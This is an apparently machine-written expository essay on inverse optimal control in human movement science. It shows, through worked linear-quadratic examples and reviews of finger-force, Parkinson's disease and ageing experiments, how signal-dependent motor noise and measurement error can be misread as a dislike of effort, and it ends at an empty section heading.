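# Motor noise and measurement error mistaken for preferences in inverse optimal control

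## How a cost is inferred from movement, and where noise enters

Inverse optimal control infers goals from movement. It assumes that whoever moves picks the movement with the lowest cost, a single number that adds up what is undesirable about a movement, such as the distance left to the target, the effort spent and any jerkiness on the way. In ordinary optimal control, an engineer writes down the cost and computes the best movement, whereas in inverse optimal control, an analyst starts with a recording of the movement and looks for the cost under which it would have been the best choice. Keshavarz, Wang and Boyd (2011), in *Imputing a Convex Objective Function*, trace the problem back to the engineer Rudolf Kalman's paper *When Is a Control System Optimal?* They apply the same reasoning to shoppers, whose purchases at different prices reveal how much they value each product.

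Scientists who study movement use inverse optimal control to find out what the nervous system minimises. In *Evidence for Composite Cost Functions in Arm Movement Planning*, Berret, Chiovetto and colleagues (2011) asked 20 seated people to close their eyes and touch a vertical bar with a fingertip, starting from five arm postures, 20 times from each. People could touch the 2.5-metre bar at any point, so the height they chose and the path they took carried information about their preferences. Of eight candidate costs from the earlier literature, a mix of two, the mechanical energy spent and the acceleration of the joints, best matched the average movements. Roboticists are interested in the same inference because a robot that can identify a person's goal early in a reach can yield or help. Mehrdad, Sabbah and colleagues (2026) have this use in mind in *Toward Global Intent Inference for Human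 Motion by Inverse Reinforcement Learning*.

This inference treats the movement as a choice, but some of what is recorded isn't chosen. Muscles carry out commands imprecisely, the senses misjudge where the hand is, and cameras make errors too. Suppose someone reaching for a target tends to correct slightly less than the remaining distance. They may not think the last centimetre is worth the effort, they may be holding back because strong commands make their arm movements more variable, or recording errors may make the corrections look weaker than they were. An analyst whose model includes neither this motor noise nor recording error will report a dislike of effort in all three cases.

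### State, command, weights and gain

The state, x, is the list of task-relevant numbers that describe the body at one moment, such as the angles and velocities of the shoulder and elbow. The command, u, is the control signal the mover sends to the muscles or motors. A cost weight is a number that sets how heavily one feature of the movement counts in the cost. The effort weight applies to the size of the commands, and a smoothness weight to jerk or another measure of abrupt change.

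Much of the theory concerns a case that can be solved exactly, in which the dynamics are linear and the cost is quadratic. The next state is Ax + Bu for fixed matrices A and B, and the cost is a sum over time of xᵀQx + uᵀRu, where Q holds the weights on errors in the state and R holds the effort weights. Doubling an error therefore quadruples its cost. The best command is proportional to the error: u = −Lx, where L, a number or matrix, is called the feedback gain. Karg, Stoll and colleagues (2022), in *Inverse Stochastic Optimal Control for Linear-Quadratic Gaussian and Linear-Quadratic Sensorimotor Control Models*, give the formula L = (R + BᵀZB)⁻¹BᵀZA, where Z represents the future cost of the state that the mover reaches next. With additive Gaussian noise in the dynamics and the senses, this is linear-quadratic-Gaussian (LQG) control. The formula gives the gain when the weights are known,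 but the analyst knows at best the gain and has to infer the weights from it.

One dimension and one step are enough to show how that works. A hand is x centimetres from a target along a line, and a command u moves it by u centimetres, so the position error becomes x + u. At each step the person minimises

q(x + u)² + r u²

where q is the weight on the error left over and r is the effort weight. At the minimum the derivative with respect to u is zero, which gives q(x + u) + r u = 0, and therefore

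u = −Lx, with L = q/(q + r).

This is Karg and colleagues' formula with A = B = 1, Z = q and R = r. Let q = 1 and r = 1/9, so that L = 0.9. From 10 centimetres away, the person commands a move of 9 centimetres towards the target, which leaves 1 centimetre, and at the next step commands a move of nine tenths of that. Commanding the full 10 centimetres would have a cost of 100/9, about 11.1. Commanding 9 has a cost of 10, made up of 1 for the remaining error and 9 for the effort, which is the lowest of any command.

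The analyst runs this backwards. Since 1/L = 1 + r/q,

r/q = 1/L − 1,

and an observed gain of 0.9 gives back 1/9. The formula is touchy at high gains. If the analyst reads the gain as 0.8 instead of 0.9, an error of about a ninth, the inferred effort weight goes from 0.11 to 0.25 and so more than doubles. A reading above 1 makes the effort weight negative, as though the person enjoyed exertion.

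Only the ratio r/q can be recovered here, because multiplying both q and r by five leaves the person's behavior unchanged. The same holds for larger models. Berret and colleagues had eight candidate costs but only seven independent weights, and they fixed the weight on joint acceleration at 1. Keshavarz and colleagues note that every possible movement is optimal in the extreme case where all the weights are zero, and they rule this case out by fixing the weight of one known part of the cost at 1. A "high effort weight" is therefore high only relative to the other weights, and underestimating how much a person cares about accuracy will produce the same number as overestimating how much they mind effort.

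### Three families of method

Real arms have many joints and nonlinear dynamics, so no simple formula gives the cost weights. Analysts search for the weights numerically, in one of three main ways.

An optimality-residual method uses the fact that a smooth cost has zero slope at its minimum. When the movement must also obey constraints such as the laws of motion, the Karush-Kuhn-Tucker (KKT) conditions replace this zero-slope condition. The analyst inserts the recorded movement into the conditions and picks the cost weights under which it violates them least. In the running example with q = 1, the condition is x + u + r u = 0, and the analyst looks for the r that brings the left-hand side closest to zero over all recorded pairs of x and u. Keshavarz and colleagues showed that if the cost is a weighted sum of known terms, this search is a convex problem, which a computer can solve quickly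 without getting stuck at a solution that is only locally best. The analyst never has to compute an optimal movement, but does need the complete sequence of states and commands, a limitation that *Online and Offline Learning of Player Objectives from Partial Observations* (2023) stresses. In *Reliability of Single-Level Equality-Constrained Inverse Optimal Control*, Bečanović, Jovanović and Bonnet (2024) describe the approach as fast but sensitive to noise.

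In trajectory-fitting methods, the analyst guesses some weights, computes the optimal movement for them, measures how far it lies from the recorded one, adjusts the guess, and repeats. These methods are also called "bilevel" because one optimisation (finding the movement) sits inside another (finding the weights). For the hand on a line, each guess at r implies that the error will shrink from x to (1 − L)x, and the analyst compares that with the recorded position. Berret and colleagues used this approach. Evaluating a single guess could take a few minutes, and their whole analysis required solving roughly 10,000 optimal control problems. Solving the forward problem repeatedly takes so much computation that Jin, Kulić and colleagues (2018), in *Inverse Optimal Control from Incomplete Trajectory Observations*, classify methods by whether they require it.

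A maximum entropy method assumes that actions are random, with probability falling exponentially in their cost, and the analyst picks the weights that make the recorded movements most probable. Mehrdad and colleagues applied such a method to 15 people reaching for a bar in the same task that Berret and colleagues had devised, and they let the weights change during the movement. When they fitted weights to each person and posture, the predicted joint angles were off by 9.6 degrees on average, compared with 15.4 for fixed weights from trajectory fitting. Joint acceleration was again important, but the secondary cost was now the smoothness of the torques instead of mechanical energy. The two analyses differ in more than the family of method, so it's hard to say what caused the change, but it suggests some caution about reading either list of weights as the nervous system's preferences. The families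 are also related. *Online and Offline Learning of Player Objectives from Partial Observations* describes a 2012 method by Levine and Koltun in which optimality residuals are derived from maximum entropy assumptions.

### One movement round the loop

The mover and the analyst both make inferences, but they face different problems. *Inverse Optimal Control Adapted to the Noise Characteristics of the Human Sensorimotor System* (Schultheis, Straub and Rothkopf, 2021) bases its method on treating the two problems separately. The mover knows what they want but not exactly where their hand is, and has to infer the state from imperfect senses. The analyst has a recording of the hand but does not know what the mover wanted or believed, or what command they sent. Karg and colleagues note that in several models of the human body the command and the perceived output are virtual quantities, which no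 instrument records. In the running example, the analyst can only treat the distance moved as the command.

Let the hand start exactly 10 centimetres from the target, with the true gain at 0.9. The person's eyes and the position sense in the arm put the distance at 9.7 centimetres. The missing 3 millimetres are sensor noise: error in what the mover's own senses report. The mover acts on it. The brain forms an estimate of the state, written x̂, and the command is −Lx̂ instead of −Lx. If the brain simply trusts the senses, the command is a move of 0.9 × 9.7 = 8.73 centimetres. (In fuller models the brain blends the senses' report with a prediction based on its own earlier estimates and commands.)

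The muscles then move the hand 8.5 centimetres. The shortfall of 2.3 millimetres is execution noise, or motor noise, the random difference between the command and what the body does. This noise changes the hand's actual position, so the next command has to deal with the 1.5 centimetres left to the target, whatever the person intended.

Finally, a camera records the hand at 9.9 centimetres from the target before the movement and 1.65 centimetres after it. The errors in these readings, 1 and 1.5 millimetres, are measurement noise. They occur in the analyst's recording, so the mover never experiences them and no later command corrects them.

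If an analyst could measure this single movement at successive points in the loop and apply the inverse formula at each one, they would get the following results.

| Noise included so far | Starting distance used (cm) | Movement used (cm) | Apparent gain | Inferred r/q |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 9 | 0.900 | 0.111 |
| Sensor | 10 | 8.73 | 0.873 | 0.145 |
| Sensor and execution | 10 | 8.5 | 0.850 | 0.176 |
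| Sensor, execution and measurement | 9.9 | 8.25 | 0.833 | 0.200 |

A few millimetres of error have raised the estimated effort weight by 80 per cent, though the person's preferences are the same in every row. A different draw of errors would have lowered the estimate. Averaging over many movements cancels some random errors, but others leave a bias that more recording does not remove.

The true error evolves as x(t + 1) = x(t) + u(t) + execution noise, where t is the step and u is the motor command. The person senses x(t) + sensor noise, and the camera records x(t) + measurement noise. The simplest models assume each noise has a mean of zero and a fixed spread. In people, the spread of both the execution noise and the sensor noise grows with the size of the signal, which considerably affects the inferred effort weight.

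The literature uses "observation noise" for two different kinds of error. Schultheis and colleagues use it for errors in the mover's senses, while *Consistent inverse optimal control for infinite time-horizon discounted nonlinear systems* (2026) uses it for errors in the recorded demonstrations. Sensory errors change what the person does, whereas recording errors change only the data, so a correction designed for one can be quite wrong for the other.

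### Random choices and systematic mistakes

A movement can also vary because the mover varies the command. In the reaching experiment of *Quantifying Motor Task Performance by Bounded Rational Decision Theory* (2018), people had limited time to prepare. In the paper's model, they choose an aim point partly at random while planning, and execution noise, which arises between the command and the movement, then scatters the hand around that point. Only the endpoint is directly observable, and it reflects both the random choice of aim point and the execution noise.

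Sometimes the variation is deliberate. *Predicting explorative motor learning using decision-making and motor noise* (2017) distinguishes exploration, which is trying different actions on purpose, from motor noise, which is the variability left when someone tries to repeat a single action. This distinction works when an experimenter can tell people to repeat an action. It is not much help with the seven-month-old in *Telling Apart Motor Noise and Exploratory Behavior, in Early Development* (2018), who bangs an object on a hard surface along a different path each time and may be either experimenting or trying and failing to repeat the same movement.

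A systematic mistake is different again, because the same input always produces the same error. If someone judges every distance 5 per cent too short, their apparent gain will be 0.855 instead of 0.9. The inverse formula will then give an effort weight of 0.17, and averaging over more movements will not change this.

Systematic mistakes can nevertheless look like noise. *Not Noisy, Just Wrong* (Beck, Ma and colleagues, 2012) illustrates this with opinion polls. A politician receives weekly approval ratings from two companies, one of which asks 900 people and the other 100. The best estimate gives the first company nine times the weight of the second. If the politician takes the plain average instead, the sampling error in the smaller poll is amplified. With true approval at 60 per cent, the standard deviation of the estimate rises from about 1.5 to 2.6 percentage points, even though the politician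 has added no randomness. Beck and colleagues think this kind of faulty computation is likely to cause most of the variability in complex tasks. If they are right, some of the scatter that analysts attribute to noisy senses comes from a bad rule, and a model with the correct amount of noise may still have the wrong source for it.

### What happens to a noise that the model leaves out

An analyst who omits one source of noise and takes the dynamics as known can adjust only the cost weights to fit the data. Karg and colleagues prove that with linear dynamics, quadratic costs and additive noise of constant size, the average movement depends on the weights and not on the noise, so an analyst who fits only the true average can safely ignore execution noise. They also show that this no longer holds once the noise grows with the command. The fitting procedure selects weights that make the misfit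 between model and data small, so the effects of the omitted noise may not show up as a visible misfit. The thesis to be tested is that, outside a few protected cases, a method that omits a source of noise must absorb its effects into the weights, where they are mistaken for the person's preferences.

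## Motor noise that grows with the command, read as a dislike of effort

Execution noise grows with the motor command. Todorov (2005), in *Stochastic Optimal Control and Estimation Methods Adapted to the Noise Characteristics*, introduces this fact by comparing an arm at rest, which lies still, with an arm in motion, which rarely lands exactly where the person intended. The main evidence comes from experiments in which people push against a fixed object. The standard deviation of the force they produce increases linearly with the average force, a result reported for steady forces in 1967 and for rapid ones in 1979. Such noise is called signal-dependent, or multiplicative, because the usual model multiplies a random number by the command.

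Nobody fully understands why the noise scales this way. Part of the explanation is probably that nerve cells fire irregularly and the body recruits them smallest first. The small cells used in a weak push each drive only a few muscle fibres, but a strong push adds larger cells that each drive many, so their irregular firing changes the force more.

Signal-dependent noise also explains the trade-off between speed and accuracy, because faster movements need larger commands. Todorov simulated a one-kilogram mass that had to move 10 centimetres and stop within 250 to 350 milliseconds, with 10,000 runs for each duration. When the noise grew with the command, slower movements ended closer to the target, as they do in people. When he kept the average magnitude of the noise the same but made it constant, slower movements were less accurate.

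### How noise replaced a preference for smoothness

When people reach for something, the speed of the hand rises and falls in a smooth bell shape. The first models to explain this left out noise and assumed that the movement minimises a cost function. Minimising duration or energy did not reproduce the bell shape, so in the 1980s researchers built smoothness directly into the cost function by penalising jerk (the rate at which acceleration changes) or changes in torque.

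In 1998 Christopher Harris and Daniel Wolpert showed that the cost function does not need a smoothness term. As Todorov recounts, they minimised only the error at the end of the movement, included signal-dependent noise, and obtained realistic trajectories. Abrupt movements require large commands, which carry more noise, so the most accurate movement is smooth.

This episode is a warning for inverse optimal control, because the preferences inferred from people's movements changed in 1998 although the movements did not. When the model left out motor noise, people seemed to care about smoothness for its own sake. With the noise included, caring about hitting the target was enough to explain how they moved. That doesn't prove that people are indifferent to smoothness, but it removes the main reason for thinking that they must value it.

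Harris and Wolpert's simulated mover planned all its commands in advance and never corrected them. In 2002, Todorov and Jordan's *Optimal feedback control as a theory of motor coordination* replaced it with one that responds to feedback. Their model has both signal-dependent noise and an explicit effort weight, r. According to their supplementary notes, they set the standard deviation of the noise at 40 or 50 per cent of the command so that the overall variability roughly matched what they had observed in experiments. They had no such measurement for r. If r is too large, the best strategy is not to move at all, so they picked a value small enough to avoid unrealistic undershooting but large enough to have some effect. An effort weight chosen this way is good enough for simulating movements, but it is not evidence of how much people dislike effort.

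In a companion paper, *A Minimal Intervention Principle for Coordinated Movement*, Todorov and Jordan give two reasons for leaving a harmless deviation uncorrected. The corrective command would add noise, and it would require effort. Both reasons favour smaller commands, and an analyst sees only that the commands are small, so the two are easy to confuse.

### How the noise inflates the effort weight

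In the running example, a hand is x centimetres from a target and the person commands a move of u centimetres. Suppose execution now adds c·u·ε to the movement, where ε is normally distributed with mean zero and standard deviation one, and c is the size of the noise relative to the command. With c = 0.3, a commanded move of 9 centimetres has a standard deviation of 2.7 centimetres.

The person can't choose ε, so the best they can do is minimise the expected cost:

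E[q(x + u + cuε)²] + r u² = q(x + u)² + q c² u² + r u².

The cross term between x + u and ε has disappeared because ε averages zero, and ε² averages one, which leaves q c² u². Setting the derivative to zero gives q(x + u) + q c² u + r u = 0, and therefore

u = −Lx, with L = q/(q + r + q c²).

With q = 1, r = 1/9 and c = 0.3, the gain is 0.833, compared with 0.9 without noise. From 10 centimetres away, the person commands a move of 8.33 centimetres. The expected cost is 16.74, of which 2.80 comes from the distance the command leaves uncovered, 6.24 from noise and 7.70 from effort. The 9-centimetre command that would be optimal without noise would have an expected cost of 17.29, so the person is right to command a shorter move.

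An analyst who leaves out the noise computes r/q = 1/L − 1 as before. With q = 1, this gives r + q c², or 0.201, when the true effort weight is 0.111. More data will not correct the error. The noise averages zero, so over thousands of reaches the mean distance moved converges to 8.33 centimetres and the estimate converges to 0.201. The analyst cannot detect the error from the fit to the average movement either, because a noise-free person with an effort weight of 0.201 would also move 8.33 centimetres.

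The bias is always upward because q c² cannot be negative. At this level of noise, someone who did not mind effort at all would have a gain of 0.917, and the analyst would infer an effort weight of 0.09. The table gives the results for other noise levels, with q fixed at 1 and the true effort weight at 0.111.

| Noise relative to command (c) | Gain | Inferred effort weight | Overstatement |
|---|---|---|---|
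| 0 | 0.900 | 0.111 | none |
| 0.1 | 0.892 | 0.121 | 9% |
| 0.2 | 0.869 | 0.151 | 36% |
| 0.3 | 0.833 | 0.201 | 81% |
| 0.5 | 0.735 | 0.361 | 225% |

A value of c from a published model can't be used directly to find the bias in this table. Todorov used a noise level of 50 per cent, but applied it independently to the command in every 10-millisecond step. Over thirty equal commands, the independent errors largely cancel, and the noise in their sum is 0.5/√30, or about 9 per cent. A c of 0.3 for a whole reach is therefore on the high side, and I expect the bias in an ordinary reaching task to be smaller than 81 per cent.

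The noise adds the same amount, q c², to everyone's estimated effort weight, so the percentage error is largest for people who hardly mind effort. If the true weight r is 0.01, noise of only 10 per cent doubles the estimate.

### The noise term beside the effort weights

Todorov derived the general version, for a body with many state variables and commands and a mover who senses the state imperfectly. Execution adds a sum of terms εᵢCᵢu to the next state, where each Cᵢ is a fixed matrix that describes how one source of noise scales with the commands and where it pushes the body. The best command is u = −Lx̂, where x̂ is the mover's estimate of the state and

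L = (R + BᵀZˣB + Σᵢ Cᵢᵀ(Zˣ + Zᵉ)Cᵢ)⁻¹ BᵀZˣA.

Zˣ, written Z in the formula without noise, is the future cost of the state the mover reaches next. Zᵉ is the extra future cost of being wrong about that state. It appears because a random push puts the hand somewhere the brain did not predict, so later commands respond to a mistaken estimate.

The only new part is the sum over i. It is added to R, so the gain at any one step depends on the two only through their total. The running example is the last step of a movement, with A = B = 1, C = c and Zˣ = q. Zᵉ is zero there because there are no later commands for a wrong estimate to affect, and the formula reduces to q/(r + q + q c²).

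The resemblance to effort extends beyond a single step to the whole movement. If sensory noise does not grow with the state, Zˣ obeys the same backward equation as in the noise-free problem, with R replaced by R plus the noise term. The average movement is then exactly that of a noise-free person whose effort weights equal this sum, which may change from step to step. In *A generalized iterative LQG method for locally-optimal feedback control*, Todorov and Li describe signal-dependent noise as having "an effect similar to an energy cost". The result does not depend on linear dynamics. In the nonlinear control law of *A Minimal Intervention Principle*, Todorov and Jordan find a noise term in the same position, with the curvature of the future cost in place of Zˣ.

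The formula needs one correction, because its derivation assumes that the mover's estimate is unbiased, meaning that the true state equals the estimate on average across all occasions when the brain arrives at that estimate. *Stochastic Optimal Control and Estimation with Multiplicative and Internal Noise*, by Damiani, Anzai and colleagues, found that this does not hold and improved the algorithm. The assumption can fail when there is internal noise, meaning random fluctuation in the brain's own estimate. This noise moves the estimate without moving the true state, so an extreme estimate is probably too extreme. The flaw does not affect the running example, where the person sees the distance exactly.

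### Why noise of constant size leaves the gain alone

Suppose the execution noise has a standard deviation of 2.5 centimetres whatever the command. The expected cost then rises by q × 2.5², or 6.25, for every possible u. This does not change which u has the lowest expected cost, so the gain stays at 0.9. The person cannot reduce the noise by commanding less, so the noise is no reason to hold back.

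Karg and colleagues prove the general result in two lemmas, which follow the average state and the mover's average estimate from step to step. In LQG control, the average next state is A times the average state minus BL times the average estimate. The estimate depends on the filter gain K, which sets how far each sensory report shifts it, and K depends on the noise. But if the estimate is right on average at the start, it stays right on average, and K drops out. Each step then multiplies the average state by A − BL. Since L doesn't depend on the noise, the noise affects only the scatter around the average.

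The second lemma covers signal-dependent noise. Its equation for the averages is the same, except that L now contains the matrices Cᵢ. L also depends on K through Zᵉ, and therefore on the sensory noise, so an analyst has to know the noise to explain even the average movement.

Todorov and Li note that even with linear dynamics, increasing the constant part of the noise can change the control law if some of the noise grows with the command. This happens in the running example if the constant and command-dependent parts come from the same random source, so that execution adds (a + cu)ε. The expected cost then gains q(a + cu)², which contains the term 2qacu, and this term shifts the best command. If the two parts are independent and the person sees the state exactly, the term vanishes.

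### Is noise just another effort cost?

A defender of the simpler method could say that 0.201 is the correct total penalty on large commands for this person, because it includes both how tiring and how inaccurate those commands are.

1. The person knows how noisy their movements are and chooses the command with the lowest expected cost.
2. The standard deviation of the noise is proportional to the command, and the cost of an error is proportional to its square, so noise adds q c² u² to the expected cost.
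3. Effort adds r u², so the command depends only on the sum r + q c².
4. Therefore r + q c² is the person's effort weight, and an analyst who reports it has made no mistake.

The first premise is an assumption about the nervous system, which a simulation by Todorov and Li makes plausible. Their simulated arm had six muscle groups and noise of 20 per cent, and it landed closer to the target when its controller was designed for the noise than when the controller was designed as if there were none. Experiments would have to show whether people also take their noise into account. Someone unaware of their own noise would command the full 9 centimetres, and there would be no inflation.

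The second premise is an approximation. If the scatter grew faster than the command, noise would penalise long reaches more than a quadratic effort cost does, and no single effort weight would fit both short and long reaches.

The conclusion does not follow even if the first three premises are true. An effort weight is useful because it describes the person and stays the same when the task changes. But q c² includes q, the weight on missing the target, so it changes whenever the importance of accuracy does. Suppose the analyst infers an effort weight of 0.201 at q = 1 and uses it to predict what the person will do at other values of q.

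| Stakes (q) | True gain | Predicted gain | Effort weight if inferred afresh |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.454 | 0.332 | 0.120 |
| 1 | 0.833 | 0.833 | 0.201 |
| 10 | 0.908 | 0.980 | 1.011 |

When the stakes rise tenfold, the analyst expects the person to fall 2 millimetres short over a 10-centimetre distance, but on average they fall 9 millimetres short. The true gain cannot exceed 1/(1 + c²), or 0.917, however high the stakes, because raising the stakes also makes noise matter more. When the stakes fall to a tenth, the analyst expects a move of 3.3 centimetres, but the person moves 4.5. An analyst who instead infers the effort weight separately at each level of stakes will conclude that the person dislikes effort about eight times as much at high stakes as at low ones, although the true weight, r, is the same throughout.

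The same mistake causes other wrong predictions. If a steadier tool halves the noise, the true gain rises to 0.882, but the predicted gain stays at 0.833. The inferred effort weight also depends on the task. In Berret and colleagues' bar-touching task, noise that shifted the hand along the bar did not spoil the touch, whereas the effort of the command counted in full. If the same people had to press a small button, that noise would matter, and an effort weight inferred from the bar task would no longer fit.

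The defender is right that 0.201 predicts the next reach as well as the truth does if the noise and the stakes stay the same. But it misstates what the person prefers, and it fails to predict what they will do in any situation where accuracy matters more or less than it did.

Changing the stakes can also separate the two terms. The apparent ratio 1/L − 1 equals r/q + c², which is 0.201 at q = 1 and 0.101 at q = 10. The difference of 0.1 is nine tenths of r, so r is 0.111 and c² is 0.09. This calculation assumes that q rose tenfold, but paying people ten times as much for a hit may not make them care ten times as much about hitting.

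### What several steps reveal

A movement made of several commands can also help distinguish motor noise from a dislike of effort. In Todorov's simulated reaches, increasing either the effort weight or the noise made the hand stop short of the target, but the effort weight had a much stronger effect.

A two-step version of the running example shows how motor noise and a dislike of effort can have different effects. The person gives two commands, and only the final distance from the target counts as error, still with q = 1 and r = 1/9. Without noise, they command 4.74 centimetres twice, because equal commands minimise the quadratic effort cost of covering a given distance. With independent noise of 30 per cent in each step, the first command is 5.70 centimetres and the second averages 3.58. The person covers more of the distance early because the second command can correct noise in the first,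 but no later command can correct noise in the second.

No effort weight alone reproduces this pattern, since a noise-free person would always command two equal moves. An analyst who fits only the effort weight will therefore notice a misfit. But analysts usually consider several costs at once, and a noise-free model with an effort weight of 0.201 and a weight of 0.10 on the distance remaining after the first step matches both average moves exactly. The second cost removes the misfit that would have revealed the noise, so the analyst will report an exaggerated dislike of effort and a wish to be near the target early that the person does not have.

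### When the scatter gives the noise away

The other obvious remedy is to measure how much the movement varies from trial to trial. This works perfectly in the simplest case, where the person always starts exactly 10 centimetres away and sees the distance correctly, and the recordings contain no error. Their moves then average 8.33 centimetres with a standard deviation of 2.50. Dividing the standard deviation by the mean gives 0.30, which is c. Subtracting c² from the apparent effort weight of 0.201 gives the true weight of 0.111.

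The analyst has to use the scatter, but a method that fits only average movements discards it. Karg and colleagues therefore fit the average and the variance together.

Noise of constant size, whether from the muscles or the camera, adds to the scatter without making the person hold back. The analyst can allow for it by recording reaches of different lengths and plotting the variance against the square of the average move. The variance is a constant plus c² times that square, so the slope gives c².

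That method fails if the person's senses also become less precise with distance. Todorov reports that errors in judging a target's position grow in proportion to its distance from the centre of gaze. Suppose the person misjudges distances with a standard deviation of 20 per cent, treats each judgement as exact, and has motor noise of 22 per cent. Their moves will scatter by 30 per cent at every distance, as if motor noise were the only source. The apparent effort weight is now 0.159. The analyst subtracts 0.09 for motor noise instead of the correct 0.048. The resulting estimate is 0.069, well below the true weight of 0.111.

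Scatter also measures a person's actual noise, which may differ from the noise they believe they have. If someone ignores their own noise and has a gain of 0.9, the apparent effort weight of 0.111 is already correct. Their moves still scatter by 30 per cent, so an analyst who subtracts 0.09 will wrongly conclude that they barely mind effort.

Some analysts treat the noise as known. Schultheis and colleagues do so in their examples because, they argue, researchers often have quite accurate models of people's noise, though their method could in principle infer it too. Any error in the assumed noise then biases the inferred effort weight. If the true c is 0.3, assuming 0.2 gives an effort weight of 0.161, assuming 0.4 gives 0.041, and assuming 0.5 gives a negative weight.

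## Do people avoid effort or avoid noise? Experiments that separate the two

When someone always reaches the same distance with the same care, a dislike of effort and a wish to avoid noise add up to a single penalty on large commands, r + qc². To find out how much of that penalty comes from effort, an experimenter has to change one part while holding the other fixed, or measure people's noise and effort separately and see which predicts their choices. Experiments of both kinds suggest that people avoid effort for its own sake, at least with their arms and fingers. In one finger-pressing task, effort counted about seven times as much as noise. But for eye movements, the wish to avoid noise may explain the entire penalty.

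### Sharing a force between two fingers

Avoiding noise and avoiding effort give a movement nearly the same shape over time, so O'Sullivan, Burdet and Diedrichsen (2009), in *Dissociating Variability and Effort as Determinants of Coordination*, studied how people divide a force between two fingers. Fifteen people pressed on two force sensors, with one finger of each hand, so that the two forces added up to a target between 4 and 16 newtons (a newton is roughly the weight of 100 grams). They held the force for seven seconds and earned more points the smaller their squared error. Any division of the force could reach the target, so the one people settled on could help show whether they were avoiding noise or effort.

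Each person also pressed with each finger alone. The standard deviation of the force increased with the force, on average by 0.82 per cent of the force for the right index finger and 1.61 per cent for the left little finger.

Extending the running example to two fingers shows why these measurements matter. Let g be the target, u₁ and u₂ the two forces, and c₁ and c₂ the noise of each finger relative to its force. If the two noises are independent, the expected cost is

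q(u₁ + u₂ − g)² + (r + q c₁²)u₁² + (r + q c₂²)u₂²,

and at the minimum

u₁/u₂ = (r + q c₂²)/(r + q c₁²).

If r is zero, the right index finger should supply 79 per cent of the force when paired with the left little finger. If r is much larger than the noise terms, the fingers should share the force equally. Any split between these two gives a value for r, because c₁ and c₂ are known. For example, a 60:40 split would make r about 0.0003 times q, or twice the average noise term. An analyst who left out noise would expect an equal split, and could explain 60:40 only by assuming that people dislike effort more in the little finger.

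The participants shared the force much more evenly than noise avoidance predicts. But the brain may judge effort relative to a finger's strength. With the average strengths in this experiment, someone minimising effort relative to strength would give the right index finger 81 per cent of the force, almost the same share as someone avoiding noise. Strong fingers also tend to be steady, so an analyst whose model has no noise term could attribute any preference for the steadier finger to its strength.

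O'Sullivan and colleagues could separate effort from noise because the correlation between finger strength and noise was only moderate (−0.48), and some weak fingers were quite steady. A model with noise and both kinds of effort explained people's choices better than one with only the two kinds of effort. This is evidence against leaving noise out of the model, though the resulting error is modest here. Noise made up about 13 per cent of the cost, so counting it as effort would overstate effort by about 15 per cent.

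All these penalties are tiny compared with the penalty for missing the target. The fitted model predicts that people will press 0.065 per cent too lightly, which is too little to detect. The method in the running example, which infers the effort weight from how far people fall short, would therefore not work for this task.

At low forces, the fingers were noisier than the proportional rule implies, but their noise grew more slowly with each extra bit of force. The steadier finger therefore had less of an advantage, and people did share low forces more evenly between the fingers. O'Sullivan and colleagues take this as evidence that people account for how their own noise actually changes with force.

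Kolossiatis, Charalambous and Burdet (2016), in *How Variability and Effort Determine Coordination at Large Forces*, ran a similar experiment with 14 people and raised the target force to 28 newtons. The weight on noise was small throughout and negligible at high forces. The weight on effort relative to strength rose with the target force until, at about 20 newtons, it roughly equalled the weight on plain effort. So even with noise in the model, effort weights estimated at one level of force don't apply at another. One possible reason is that neither effort term has quite the right form.

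The figure of seven to one may also overstate the importance of effort. Plain effort predicts equal sharing, so anything else that makes the two hands behave alike will look like effort. The neuroscience centre Bordeaux Neurocampus describes a tracking experiment in which people kept moving both hands in the same way, even though this caused unnecessary movement in one task and more noise in another. In *How virtual and mechanical coupling impact bimanual tracking*, coupled hands also mostly contributed equally, although the left was expected to do less because it is noisier. If people have a similar habit when pressing with two fingers, some of what O'Sullivan and colleagues count as effort is a tendency towards symmetry.

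### Slowness in Parkinson's disease

People with Parkinson's disease move slowly. They may slow down to stay accurate because their movements are noisier, or they may have become less willing to exert effort.

*Moving, fast and slow*, a review of this slowness, describes an experiment in which seven patients who were taking their medication reached for targets at several distances until they had completed 20 reaches within a required speed range for each condition. The patients managed this but needed more attempts than healthy people, especially when the reach required strong acceleration and braking. O'Sullivan and colleagues, discussing the same work, point out that the patients were as accurate as the healthy group at matched speeds. If the patients had been slowing down to compensate for extra noise, they should have been less accurate at normal speed.

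An inverse method that ignores noise would estimate a higher effort weight for the patients, and these data support that conclusion. Ignoring noise has little effect on the comparison because both groups have the same noise, so the inflation in the estimated weights cancels when the analyst subtracts one from the other.

The cancellation assumes that patients and healthy people care equally about hitting the target. A patient who cares less about hitting it may look just like one who minds effort more. Stakes clearly matter to patients. In *Motivational Modulation of Self-Initiated and Externally Triggered Movement Speed Induced by Threat*, the threat of a mild electric shock made patients 8 to 9 per cent faster and healthy people 13 to 15 per cent faster, a difference between the groups that was not statistically significant. Without the threat, the patients were evidently not moving as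 fast as they could. But seven people is a small sample from which to conclude that noise plays no part in patients' slowness.

### Why older people move more slowly

Effort and noise are also the two candidate explanations for why people slow with age, but here the evidence is less clear. *Slower Visuomotor Corrections with Unchanged Latency are Consistent with Optimal Adaptation* supports the noise explanation. In its tracking task, older people moved their hands more than young people but achieved less, which is hard to explain as a choice. Under the noise explanation, their slower corrections are a sensible response to increased noise.

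Summerside, Courter and colleagues, in *Effort cost of reaching prompts vigor reduction in older adults*, measured the energy that young and old people used while reaching. Older people used more energy to reach at a given speed, but they started moving earlier when the reward was larger, which suggests that they still cared about rewards. CU Boulder's account of the research, *Why do we move slower the older we get* (2024), reports that young adults with a few extra pounds to move behaved like the older ones, reacting more quickly to save energy. The researchers infer that effort costs explain why older people reach more slowly, although Medical Xpress (2024) notes that the experiment can't completely rule out a role for the brain's reward centres.

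Adding weight does not by itself separate effort from noise, because a heavier arm needs larger and therefore noisier commands. *Comparing arm to whole-body motor control disambiguates age-related deterioration from compensation* argues more broadly that the designs of earlier ageing studies were not suited to testing directly whether older people are compensating for a decline.

If older people are noisier, the errors no longer cancel when an analyst compares age groups. In the running example, suppose young and old people have the same true effort weight of 0.111, but noise of 20 and 30 per cent respectively. A method that assumes no noise will infer effort weights of 0.151 and 0.201, and the analyst will conclude that older people mind effort a third more. The energy measurements show that older people use more energy to reach, but part of an inferred difference in effort weights could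 still come from noise.

### Adding weight and taking away the target

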